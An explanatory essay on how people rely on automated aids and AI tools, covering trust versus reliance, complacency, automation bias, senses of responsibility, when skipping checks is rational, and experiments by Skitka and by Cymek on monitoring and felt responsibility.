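# Relying on AI and staying responsible for the decision

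## What reliance, complacency and responsibility mean

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. An automated aid is automation that leaves a person involved in the decision. For example, a spell checker marks words and a writer decides what to change; a screening program ranks job applicants and a recruiter decides whom to invite; an autopilot holds a course while a crew watches the instruments. Researchers disagree about whether relying more on an aid makes the decision less the person's own. Some hold that a person may rely on an aid for almost everything and still own the result, while others hold that the sense of ownership weakens as reliance increases.

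Everyday words make the dispute hard to follow because one word can mean several things. People say they "trust" a navigation app when they mean that they like it, that they expect it to be right, or that they follow its directions.

### Trust, reliance and checking

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting an aid's output, or its silence, determine what one does. Lee and See treat reliance as either on or off for ease of discussion, but acknowledge that in practice it comes in degrees.

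They connect the attitude with the behaviour through a chain borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Information and experience produce beliefs about the aid, the beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances permit, which they often do not. An operator who trusts the automation may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect what she does, however much she trusts it. Similarly, a clerk who distrusts a program may follow it all afternoon because the queue is long.

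Slides from a 2021 event at the US National Academies, which cite work by Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, report a positive but often low correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it, and warn against using one as a proxy for the other. An employer who surveys staff about their trust in a new tool therefore learns fairly little about how much they let it decide.

Lee and See are more concerned with whether a person's trust matches what the automation can do, which they call calibration, than with whether trust is high or low. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and it may lead to misuse, which means relying on the automation when one should not. Distrust is trust that falls short of those capabilities, and it may lead to disuse, which means rejecting help that would have been good. They illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose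 automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits.

Trust can also be too coarse. It has good resolution when differences in capability produce corresponding differences in trust, and it is specific when it applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A writer with specific trust in a spell checker lets the software correct "recieve" but looks up surnames herself. Lee and See trace trust to the automation's record so far (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. Their account implies that heavy reliance is not a fault in itself, because someone with well-calibrated trust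 should rely heavily on a very capable aid.

Checking means comparing an aid's output with other available evidence before acting on it. When the aid is right, an observer may not be able to tell from a decision whether anyone checked. Suppose one recruiter reads every application, forms her own view and finds that the software's ranking was right, while a colleague accepts the ranking without opening any applications. Both invite the same people, although only the first recruiter checked.

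A researcher needs a conflict trial to tell such people apart. This is a test case in which the aid is wrong and the person has the evidence to see it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) built conflict trials into a hiring exercise in *Check the box!*. Each of two tasks had ten applicants. The dashboard overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Its front page showed only the overall assessments, so participants had to open the applicants' detailed pages to find the errors. A participant who never opened those pages had not checked the assessments.

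### Complacency, and how much checking is enough

Complacency means checking an aid's output less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. If it meant any failure to check, nearly everyone would be complacent, since hardly anybody checks a pocket calculator's sums by hand. Calling someone complacent therefore requires a standard for how much checking is enough, and that standard can't be inferred from the fact that something went wrong.

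In a simple case, one can calculate whether skipping a check is complacent. Let *p* be the probability that the aid is wrong, *q* the probability that a check catches the error, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose the aid errs once in 200 cases, each uncaught error loses £1,000 and a check always catches the error. A check is then worth up to £5, so someone who could do it for £2 of her time but never does is complacent. If the aid errs only once in 20,000 cases, the check is worth five pence, and the same behaviour is sensible.

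Monitoring an instrument over hours is much harder to judge, because the judgment depends on how often the person should have looked. SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, says in its discussion of air traffic controllers that calling someone complacent requires showing that they checked a variable less often than was optimal, given what the system was doing at the time, and that the optimal rate is very difficult to define rigorously. A missed signal does not prove complacency either, because someone who looks at exactly the right intervals will still miss what happens between looks.

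Some papers have tried to supply the missing standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does so for a flight simulation in which the participant has several tasks and automation handles one of them. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, then uses the penalties to find a best strategy against which real people can be compared. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, where reliability matters a great deal, and it means that two careful analysts who set penalties differently could disagree about whether the same operator was complacent.

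The difficulty is significant because complacency tends to arise when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). An operator who turns from the automated gauge to a manual task that needs her may be neglecting the gauge or using her attention well. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) credits a version of this argument to Moray and notes that the field has no universally accepted definition of complacency.

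Psychologists distinguish complacent behaviour from a general tendency towards it. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) developed a questionnaire to measure that tendency, which they regard as similar to trust but distinct from it. The tendency does not reliably predict behaviour. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability was constant. People who scored high on an earlier complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, 90 participants solved traffic-route problems with advice from an AI system. Those who received reasons with the advice said they were less inclined to hand work over to the system, yet they behaved more complacently. Judging whether someone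 is complacent therefore requires looking at what she checks rather than relying on how she describes herself.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is following an aid's cues instead of carefully searching for and weighing evidence. It produces two kinds of error, both of which can be illustrated with a single letter.

A writer means to tell a client, Ms Thorne, that the company is now able to refund her, but types "not" instead of "now". The spell checker doesn't flag "not" because it is a correctly spelled word, and the writer assumes the letter is correct. This is an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Further down, the checker flags "Thorne" and suggests "Throne". The writer accepts the change, although a signed letter from the client, showing the correct spelling, is on her desk. This is a commission error, in which a person follows a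 wrong recommendation although better evidence was available.

The omission error resembles complacency, and the two ideas overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey observed that researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias separately, and proposed a single model of both based on attention. Separate terms are still useful because complacency concerns how much a person checks, while automation bias concerns what the aid's cue replaces. Checking does not always prevent automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues point out from earlier research that some people look up the necessary information and still follow the incorrect advice.

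### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "trust". It can refer to assigned responsibility, a duty for the decision that a role, an instruction or a rule gives to a person. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, call this role responsibility. They contrast it with causal responsibility, the human's actual contribution to what the human and the machine bring about together. Assigning someone a role doesn't determine how much she contributes. Their example is a person who gets all her information about an event through a system. She may have full charge of the decision on paper but very little to add to it.

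"Causal share" here means how much of the final decision the person determines, rather than the aid. Douer and Meyer compute it from how uncertain the person's action remains once the aid's output is known. It ranges from zero, when the output fixes the action, to one, when the action is independent of the output.

Felt responsibility is a person's sense that the decision and its outcome are theirs. Douer and Meyer also measured something similar but not identical, which they call subjective responsibility, by asking participants to evaluate their own contribution. A captain, for example, may correctly judge that the autopilot did most of the flying and still regard the flight as entirely her responsibility. She would score low on a questionnaire about contribution but high on one about ownership.

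Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to others and to bear the consequences, including legal liability. Kupfer and colleagues complain that writers often use "accountability" and "responsibility" interchangeably. They define accountability as the obligation to explain and justify, which often comes from legislation or an organisation. Responsibility, in their view, has more to do with the duty of completing a task, and individuals can take it on themselves. For example, a recruiter is responsible for selecting qualified staff, and others can demand that she justify her choices.

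"Responsibility" here covers both a duty that somebody assigns and a duty that a person feels, and the difference matters when reading experiments. Kupfer and colleagues told one group of participants in writing that they were responsible for the selection and would answer questions afterwards about their reasoning. This instruction assigned responsibility and announced some accountability. The researchers asked separately whether participants felt responsible.

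All four senses apply to the *Royal Majesty*. Its officers had a duty to navigate. For 24 hours a faulty system largely determined where the ship went, so the officers had only a small causal role in its course. After the grounding, investigators examined what the officers had done and failed to do. We cannot infer from these facts what any of the officers felt, during those hours or later.

### How reliance and responsibility could be related

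The table below crosses reliance with felt responsibility and puts an imagined person in each cell.

| | High felt responsibility | Low felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| **High reliance** | An airline captain lets the autopilot fly most of the route and regards every minute of the flight as hers to answer for. | A recruiter invites the five applicants at the top of the software's ranking and tells those who complain that the system chose. |
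| **Low reliance** | A radiologist reads each scan before she opens the software's marks, overrules them when she disagrees, and broods for weeks over a tumour she missed. | A trainee lawyer ignores the research tool and looks up the cases by hand, because the firm requires it. He thinks of the advice as belonging to the partner who signs it. |

Each of these people is easy to imagine, so either feeling is possible whether reliance is high or low. The captain is not complacent if she watches her instruments as often as the autopilot's record and the danger require. The recruiter's shrug doesn't change the responsibility assigned to him. The trainee's detachment has nothing to do with a machine. The table doesn't show how many real people belong in each cell, or whether a person who begins to rely more on an aid moves from one column to the other.

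Reliance and felt responsibility may be independent, meaning that how much someone relies on an aid would not predict how responsible she feels. People who hold this view use the example of a spell checker. They argue that a writer who leaves her spelling to software is as much the author of the letter as before.

Felt responsibility may instead fall as reliance rises, so that most people resemble the recruiter or the radiologist. Those who hold this position appeal to diffusion of responsibility, which means feeling less responsible for a task because one shares it with other people or with a machine. Kupfer and colleagues adopt it as one explanation of automation bias. On their account, people who share a decision with a system feel less responsible for it, so they put in less effort and therefore accept its recommendations more readily. The same pattern could also arise if people first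 relied heavily on the system and then came to feel less responsible. Counting the people in each of the four cells would not show which had happened.

Someone who hands more of her work to an aid might also feel more responsible, because she chose to hand it over and will have to live with the result. None of the three main positions in the dispute takes this view.

The remaining position holds that reliance and responsibility are linked by definition, using Douer and Meyer's causal sense of responsibility. The more an aid's output determines what a person does, the less the person determines it. If the table's columns showed causal share instead of felt responsibility, the captain's and the trainee's cells would have to be empty, because nobody can let an aid settle a decision and also settle it herself. Surveys of how responsible people feel are not evidence for or against this claim,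 and someone who accepts it may still think that felt responsibility falls with reliance, rises with it or is unrelated to it.

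## The case that relying on a tool leaves responsibility intact

People who regard reliance and felt responsibility as independent can start from an aid that most people who write at a keyboard already use. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Writers rely on spell checkers every day.
2. They still regard the text as theirs.
3. Readers still blame them for the errors that remain.
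4. Relying on a tool therefore does not entail giving up responsibility for the result.

Few people would dispute that writers rely on spell checkers, and some rely on them heavily. *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* reports that poor spellers were more likely than good ones to say they put less effort into spelling when they had the checker.

Writers' remarks give some support to the claim about ownership. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), one writer called grammar and spelling "inconsequential", a menial task that AI can take over without affecting anyone's voice. This support is limited, because the writer's sense of ownership survived due to the delegated work not mattering much, and it might not survive delegating work that does. Feeling that a text is one's own also differs from accepting responsibility for its mistakes, since a novelist may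 feel that every sentence is hers and still blame the printer for a misprint.

Figueredo and Varnhagen tested the claim about blame in 2005. They asked undergraduates to read an essay and then judge both the essay and its author. Some versions had no spelling errors, some had homophone errors (such as "their" for "there"), and some had errors that a spell checker typically flags. The researchers told some students that the author had used a spell checker, told others that the author had not, and told the rest nothing about it. The students thought less of the author and the essay when they saw errors that a spell checker would normally flag. They also said they would be more likely to blame the author than the spell checker.

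This experiment is good evidence that readers hold writers accountable, but weaker evidence about reliance. Readers thought less of writers for errors that the software would have flagged, rather than for homophones. Flagged errors suggest that the writer ignored the checker or never ran it, while a writer who relies on it too much is more likely to leave a homophone. The experiment also measured what readers thought, so it doesn't show how responsible writers feel.

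### What the argument proves

If its premises are true, the spell-checker argument proves that people can rely on a tool and still be responsible for their decisions. That means an employer can't infer from heavy use of a tool that her staff have stopped taking responsibility for theirs.

The argument does not prove that heavy reliance and a sense of responsibility usually coexist. Suppose that 90 of every 100 recruiters who seldom consult a ranking feel responsible for their shortlists, but only 60 of every 100 who consult it constantly do. Those 60 rely heavily on the ranking and still feel responsible, but feeling responsible is less common among recruiters who rely on it more. The argument also does not prove that people keep checking the work. A writer can regard a letter as hers and accept the blame for its mistakes without ever having reread it.

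The argument is stronger for assigned responsibility, because whoever assigns a duty can decide that relying on a tool never discharges it. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) gives the example of Cursor, an AI coding tool whose users agree that they are "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". On an ordinary reading of the contract, users keep that duty even if they delegate the evaluation to something else, including the provider's own classifier. GitHub's documentation describes the permission prompt as a key safety mechanism, and also describes an autopilot mode in which the user grants full permissions and the task runs without further approval. Cursor's terms establish who bears the risk if the code fails, but they are not evidence that anyone evaluated it.

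### How far other aids resemble a spell checker

Five features make the spell checker a favourable case. The table compares it with three aids that people use for weightier decisions.

| Feature of a spell checker | Hiring score | Diagnostic aid | Drafted legal brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is narrow | No. The score sums up a whole application. | Often. Many aids look for one condition. | No. The draft combines facts, law and argument. |
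| The user can see each suggestion | In part. She sees the score but perhaps not what produced it. | In part. She sees the alerts but not the cases that the aid missed. | No. The software's choices look like the rest of the text. |
| Checking is cheap | No. She has to read the application. | Sometimes. She may need a second reading or another test. | In part. She can look up a citation quickly, but testing the argument takes longer. |
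| The user could do the task unaided | Yes for 20 applicants, hardly for 2,000. | Yes, while she keeps the skill. | Yes for a competent lawyer, but more slowly. |
| People agree on who is to blame | Less clearly. Recruiter, employer and supplier may all have a part. | Less clearly. Clinician, hospital and supplier may all have a part. | Largely. The lawyer answers for what she files. |

A writer who gives AI a narrow task stays in charge of everything else. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) examines how students use AI for professional messages and orders the roles they described from least to most autonomous: corrector, polisher, composer, advisor and deliberator. A corrector fixes spelling and grammar, while a deliberator works out the message and writes it. Somewhere between those two roles, the student stops writing text for the system to review and starts reviewing text the system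 wrote. A lawyer who has AI draft a brief has passed that point, but a radiologist who reads the scan before looking at the software's marks has not.

The students judged AI-written text by whether it avoided looking like AI and whether it sounded like them. A brief could pass both tests and still cite a case that does not exist. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) provides more direct evidence against extending the argument to drafted text. People who had AI assistance were generally less willing to take responsibility if the finished text was criticized for faults such as plagiarism or discrimination, especially when the AI had generated content.

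Users who can see an AI's suggestion may still be unable to tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) contrasts AI systems with tools whose failures are easier to notice. A broken shovel looks and feels broken. Radiologists can see when a patient stops holding his breath during an MRI scan, and they pause it because they know the images will be inaccurate. Pilots memorize what to do when an indicator lights up. Most AI systems give no comparable warning, so their users must rely on general claims about reliability. A confidence rating may not help, because a tiny change to the input can produce a wildly incorrect answer with a high rating.

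A basic spell checker gives no warning when someone types "not" instead of "now". But its users can easily learn that it only checks whether a word exists, so they know to reread for real words that don't make sense. A recruiter who doesn't know which details of an application affect its score can't direct her checking in the same way.

A writer can check the spelling of "recieve" at a glance, but a recruiter checking her software's results has to open the applications, which is much of the work her employer bought the software to avoid. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues studied people who used an AI ranking to select staff. Those who looked up no information about the applicants made poor selections, while more intensive searching was associated with better ones. A lawyer can look up a case cited in a draft in a few minutes, but she has no equally quick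 way to find a precedent the draft left out.

A person checking an aid's output needs some of the skill that the aid replaces. Buijsman and colleagues collect evidence that this skill can fade. In one study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on decision support, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. In another, auditors who had worked mainly with support systems were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. Buijsman and colleagues do not regard every such loss as harmful. A programmer who loses some of her ability to code alone may still be better off if she and the software together write better code than she used to. The same defence works for a poor speller who uses a spellchecker, but much less well for a doctor whose hospital expects her to overrule the aid when it is wrong.

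Institutions can copy the spell checker's norm about blame more easily than its other features, because they only have to announce it. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026) summarises discussions in which researchers who study the universe and matter adopted the principle that "Machines cannot relieve humans of their responsibility." They agreed that the user of an AI system remains responsible for checking its output. They also held that a language model cannot be an author of a scientific publication, and that the human author must verify any text, figures or code the model helped produce.

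Academic publishers' disclosure rules treat spelling tools differently from software that writes. Springer Nature's 2025 policy did not require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing", which covers improvements to the grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone of human-written text. Authors had to document other uses of a language model, and a human had to be accountable for the final text. Elsevier's 2025 rules likewise required no declaration for basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation.

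Some courts make a similar distinction. The Supreme Court of New South Wales introduced a practice note on generative AI in February 2025, and its definition of the term leaves out software that merely corrects spelling or grammar. A lawyer who uses generative AI to prepare written submissions must verify that the authorities she cites exist and are accurate, and she may not rely solely on another generative AI tool to do so.

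These exemptions support the spell-checker argument in its original setting, since publishers and courts evidently think that correcting spelling doesn't change who the author is. The argument doesn't automatically extend to a brief drafted by AI, because the same institutions require people who rely on AI to generate text to disclose or verify more, although they hold the author answerable in both cases.

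### When not checking is reasonable

A critic might still object that people who rely on an aid stop checking it, but defenders also argue that not checking can be rational. If an aid is rarely wrong and checking takes time away from more useful work, someone who cares about the result may reasonably accept the output without checking it.

Moray and Inagaki made an argument of this kind in 2000 about operators who monitor automated systems. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, they object that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when poor system design may be at fault. They argue that complacency can be judged only against an optimal rate of monitoring, so a missed signal alone doesn't prove it.

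Suppose the pressure in a tank takes at least ten minutes to rise from normal to dangerous, and an operator needs two minutes to respond. She can safely check the gauge every eight minutes. If she checked every minute, she would neglect other instruments for no benefit. Now suppose a valve sticks and the pressure becomes dangerous in 90 seconds. She will probably miss it, but the fault lies with a design that allows the tank to fail faster than she had reason to expect. Even if she looks at the right moment, she may not detect the problem. According to SKYbrary, detection depends on how clearly a signal stands out from the noise and how much evidence the observer wants before acting.

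*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* shows how such a standard can change the interpretation of an experiment. It applies a flight-simulation model to earlier data and finds that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time. The inefficiency looks like complacency, but the improvement does not fit the explanation that reliable automation had made them complacent.

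The standard is easier to calculate when a person handles separate items instead of watching a gauge. Imagine an office worker whose software assigns invoices to accounts. Checking an invoice costs her 1 minute and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error costs 60 minutes. If *p* is the proportion of invoices that the software gets wrong, a check saves on average:

*p* × 0.8 × 60 = 48*p* minutes

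Checking every invoice therefore pays only if more than about 1 in 48, or 2.1%, is wrong.

If 1 invoice in 200 is wrong, a batch of 1,000 contains five errors on average, which cost her 300 minutes if she checks nothing. Checking the whole batch would take 1,000 minutes and still miss one error, for a total of 1,060 minutes. If 1 in 20 is wrong, checking nothing costs 3,000 minutes and checking everything costs 1,600. (These figures assume that correcting an error takes no extra time once she has found it.)

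The calculation can lead to a bad decision if a person enters the wrong numbers. If the office worker's skill fades until she finds only 40% of errors, checking every invoice is worthwhile only if more than 1 in 24 is wrong. She then has less reason to check because she has become worse at it. An employer might do better to restore her skill than to let her check less.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on whose losses count. A recruiter may lose no time when a hiring score wrongly rejects a good applicant, so if she considers only her own time, she has no reason to check. If she takes responsibility for the decision, she has to count the applicant's loss as well. If the loss from each missed error is counted as 6,000 minutes and the other figures stay the same, checking everything is worthwhile once more than 1 item in 4,800 is wrong. The argument that not checking is rational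 therefore depends partly on what the person already feels responsible for.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose paper Aerossurance discusses, proposes replacing the label "complacency" with an account of how people perceive and tolerate risk. An office worker who skips checking invoices because she believes 1 in 200 is wrong, when the true figure is 1 in 20, has misperceived the risk. Her colleague may know the true figure and skip the checks anyway because he tolerates the risk. She needs better information, while he needs a reason to care about the errors.

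She can't get that information if she never checks. A lack of complaints may mean that the software is accurate, or that nobody has found its errors yet. Aerossurance describes a railway case from May 2015, in which a team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from their work site without stopping the trains. Nothing went wrong, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch, and a near miss followed. The case doesn't involve automation, but someone who stops checking software because nothing bad has happened so far is reasoning the same way.

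Occasional sampling is therefore necessary even when checking everything would waste time. A software update or an unfamiliar type of invoice could raise the error rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 without visibly changing the output. Suppose the office worker checks 50 random invoices from each monthly batch of 1,000. Her chance of finding two or more errors in a month is less than 2% at the old rate and about 60% at the new one, so finding two would give her a good reason to check more. The sample takes her 50 minutes a month. If she failed to notice the change, she would lose 1,400 minutes a month more than if she checked everything.

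Small samples are much less useful when errors are rare but disastrous. If a diagnostic aid makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, a doctor who checks 50 cases a month will almost certainly miss it. Her hospital would need another safeguard, such as testing the aid after each update on a large set of past cases with known outcomes.

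## The case that reliance makes people feel less responsible and check less

Checking works only if the person doing it keeps caring about errors. Those who think people feel less responsible as they rely more on AI expect the checker to care less once she shares the task with a machine. They draw this idea from research on groups of people.

### Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility

Social loafing means making less effort on a task in a group than one would make alone. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the example that each person claps and cheers less loudly in a group than alone. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research project for NASA, cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that is closer to what users of automation do. People watching a computer screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups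 of three as they did alone.

Diffusion of responsibility is one explanation. JoVE, which publishes science videos, describes a group member who feels less accountable and thinks that her own efforts don't matter much to the outcome. The best-known evidence comes from Darley and Latané's work on bystanders. *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?*, by the consultancy The Decision Lab, summarises their finding that people feel less urgency and responsibility to act when they believe others also know about the situation. It compares these bystanders with an operator who notices something odd on a dashboard and assumes that somebody would have caught a serious problem earlier.

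Loafing (putting in less effort) and diffusion of responsibility (feeling less responsible) can each occur without the other. Someone who double-checks a colleague's nearly flawless work may check less carefully because there are few errors to find, yet still feel responsible for the whole batch.

Cymek and colleagues (2023) write in *Lean back or lean in?* that people loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a co-worker performs well, and when the group's contributions duplicate one another. Loafing can occur even in teams of two, and their evidence for this includes *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), in which Cymek had people cross-check an automated system alone or with a partner. They also describe an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the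 other. After seeing that the first person made almost no errors, the second person checked less often as time went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

An accurate aid meets most of these conditions. It performs well, and a person who checks it repeats work it has already done. If her check confirms the output, her employer can't tell from the decision that she checked. As the aid improves, her position becomes more like the second inspector's.

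### Treating an aid as a co-worker

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who worked with and without an automated aid. To explain their results, they proposed that people respond to an aid partly as they would to a co-worker. This is consistent with work by Nass and others, cited by Cymek and colleagues, which found that people readily perceive computers as teammates and apply social rules to them, including politeness.

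If an aid is a kind of co-worker, diffusion and loafing could reinforce each other in a loop:

1. The aid takes over part of the task, such as watching the gauges.
2. The operator feels less responsible for that part.
3. She makes less effort on it.
4. Because she looks less, she depends more on the aid's alerts, which returns her to the first step.

Kupfer and colleagues use the middle of this sequence to explain why recruiters accept a system's recommendations. The return to the first step matters because it could turn a small change into a large one. Suppose that 10 extra points of reliance lower an operator's sense of responsibility enough to add another 5 points of reliance, which add 2.5 more, and so on. The total increase would approach 20 points. If each round added more than the one before, the operator would eventually stop checking.

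The loop can occur even when the operator does not overestimate the aid. She may know that it makes mistakes and still feel that catching them is no longer quite her job. The loop therefore differs from Lee and See's overtrust, which better information about the aid's record might correct.

According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her colleagues also suggested possible causes other than diffusion of responsibility: people prefer whatever takes the least mental effort, and they defer to computers as authorities. The article adds that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt herself before she doubts the machine. Any of these could make someone follow a wrong prompt without feeling less responsible for the outcome.

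### Skitka's flight simulation

The first study in Skitka's NASA report tested whether people watch their instruments less carefully when they have an aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away too long lost the chance to respond.

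Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do, and the other half had only the instruments. Skitka's team told the students with the aid that it could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that their other instruments were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. All twelve were conflict trials, because the map or gauges showed the right answer.

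| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. The unaided students had no announcements for any event, so these six were like any others to them. This comparison is the study's main strength, because it shows that the aid's presence caused the omission errors. Ordinary inattention would have produced them in both groups. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which led to even more errors. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six instructions, and only one student followed none.

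The aided group nevertheless did better overall. It gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 journal article, the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones on monitoring. The NASA report's figures support that only for the events on which the aid failed, not for all 100 together.

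The aided students averaged almost exactly 88, the score a student would have got by always following the aid. They caught or resisted between five and six of the aid's twelve failures, but they also got about five of the easy events wrong, which roughly cancelled the gain. They were still checking, though much less effectively than the students without the aid.

The students' estimates of the aid's reliability support the loop in one respect. After the flights, they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events and given correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. People who think an aid misses nearly one event in five have good reason to keep watching the gauges. Overestimating the aid can't explain why these students didn't, unless they thought it was more reliable during the flights than they did afterwards.

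The evidence about effort is less favourable. If the loop holds, people with an aid should try less hard, but the two groups rated their effort as equal. The questions were not well suited to detecting a difference, since they asked whether students had tried to respond faster or track better on every trial. A student could honestly say yes and still have stopped looking at the gauges between alerts. The aided students also tracked the target no better than the others, so they don't seem to have moved their spare attention to the joystick task.

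### What the responsibility answers show

Skitka's team also asked the aided students whether they agreed that "The AMA [automated monitoring aid] allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events", and whether they agreed with the same statement about the map task. Among 39 students, agreement appears to correlate at .44 with omission errors and at .66 with commission errors. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The surviving scan of the table lacks one row of figures, so matching numbers to labels takes some inference, but no other arrangement fits the written results.

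These correlations are substantial, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about .14 to .66 for omission errors and from about .44 to .81 for commission errors. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for commission errors, but it is harder to say what the correlations mean.

Students answered the questions after the last flight, so their answers can't show which came first. Someone who felt less responsible might have watched the gauges less, as the loop requires. But someone who had followed the aid throughout for some other reason might have looked back and concluded that she had left the gauges to it. The loop includes influence in both directions, so its supporters can accept both accounts. They still need evidence for the first, because if feeling less responsible doesn't make people check less, there is no loop, and the students were just accurately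 describing what they did.

A favourable view of the aid might also explain both the off-loading answers and the errors. Students who agreed that the aid helped them respond more accurately made more errors, with correlations that appear to be .44 for omission errors and .59 for commission errors. Suppose this belief correlated at .7 with the off-loading answers, an invented but plausible figure for two opinions about the same machine. Among students with equal belief in the aid, the correlation between off-loading and omission errors would then fall from .44 to about .21, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 39. The correlation with commission errors would fall from .66 to about .43, so some of that link would remain.

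Skitka states that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall pattern somewhat contradictory. But in the table, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors, with correlations of −.35 and −.44. The statement in the text seems to be a mistake. If the table is right, the pattern is not contradictory, because students who thought better of the aid followed it more and made more errors. One would also expect this pattern if trust led to the errors without any change in responsibility.

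A more basic problem is that the wording is ambiguous. To "off-load responsibility for gauge events" may mean to hand over the blame if something goes wrong, or to hand over the job of watching the gauges. A parent can give a babysitter responsibility for bedtime and still feel responsible for her child. The NASA report describes the answers as reflecting the idea that the aid was there to take over the monitoring. On that reading, the correlation comes close to comparing two measures of reliance, since it shows that students who let the aid watch the gauges missed more events when it failed to report them.

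Only the aided students answered these questions. The second step of the loop is a claim that people feel differently responsible with and without an aid, but the study doesn't compare the two.

### Worse performance without a loss of felt responsibility

Cymek and colleagues made that comparison in 2023. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it had supposedly found. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they uncovered and for how long. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, five defects had no mark.

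Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students who worked alone found 4.2. The two groups uncovered about as much of each board and took about as long. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility for the task similarly, and both groups largely agreed that they felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. If so, performance can decline without the loss of felt responsibility that forms the middle step of the loop.

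The experiment is too small to settle the matter, because a single question about responsibility could easily miss a modest difference between groups of about 20. The evidence for a difference in defects found is also weak, since the reported significance of .029 fits a one-sided test and a two-sided test would put it above the usual .05. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis found almost the reverse pattern. People who filled gift bags with cotton balls tended to report the least effort when they had a robot partner, but they filled as many bags as before.

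Another, simpler explanation for the decline is that checking became less useful. In Skitka's simulation, a student without an aid had to find all 100 events herself. With the aid, her own watching made a difference only to the six events that it failed to announce and the six on which it misled her. Each glance at the gauges was much less likely to matter, however responsible she felt. In the circuit-board experiment, the students with the robot had searched 240 images without finding a defect that it had missed, so it is understandable that they paid less attention. The same explanation could apply to the inspectors of chemical products.

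### The duty to look and the blame for the result

Supporters of the loop have a good reply to the objection about wording, which is that responsibility for watching the gauges is the kind that matters. A person may feel answerable for the result but feel no duty, while using the aid, to look for what it has missed. The writer who accepts the blame for a letter she never reread may be an example. Students who agreed that they had off-loaded responsibility for the gauges were reporting that they had lost this sense of duty, even if they would have apologised for every missed event.

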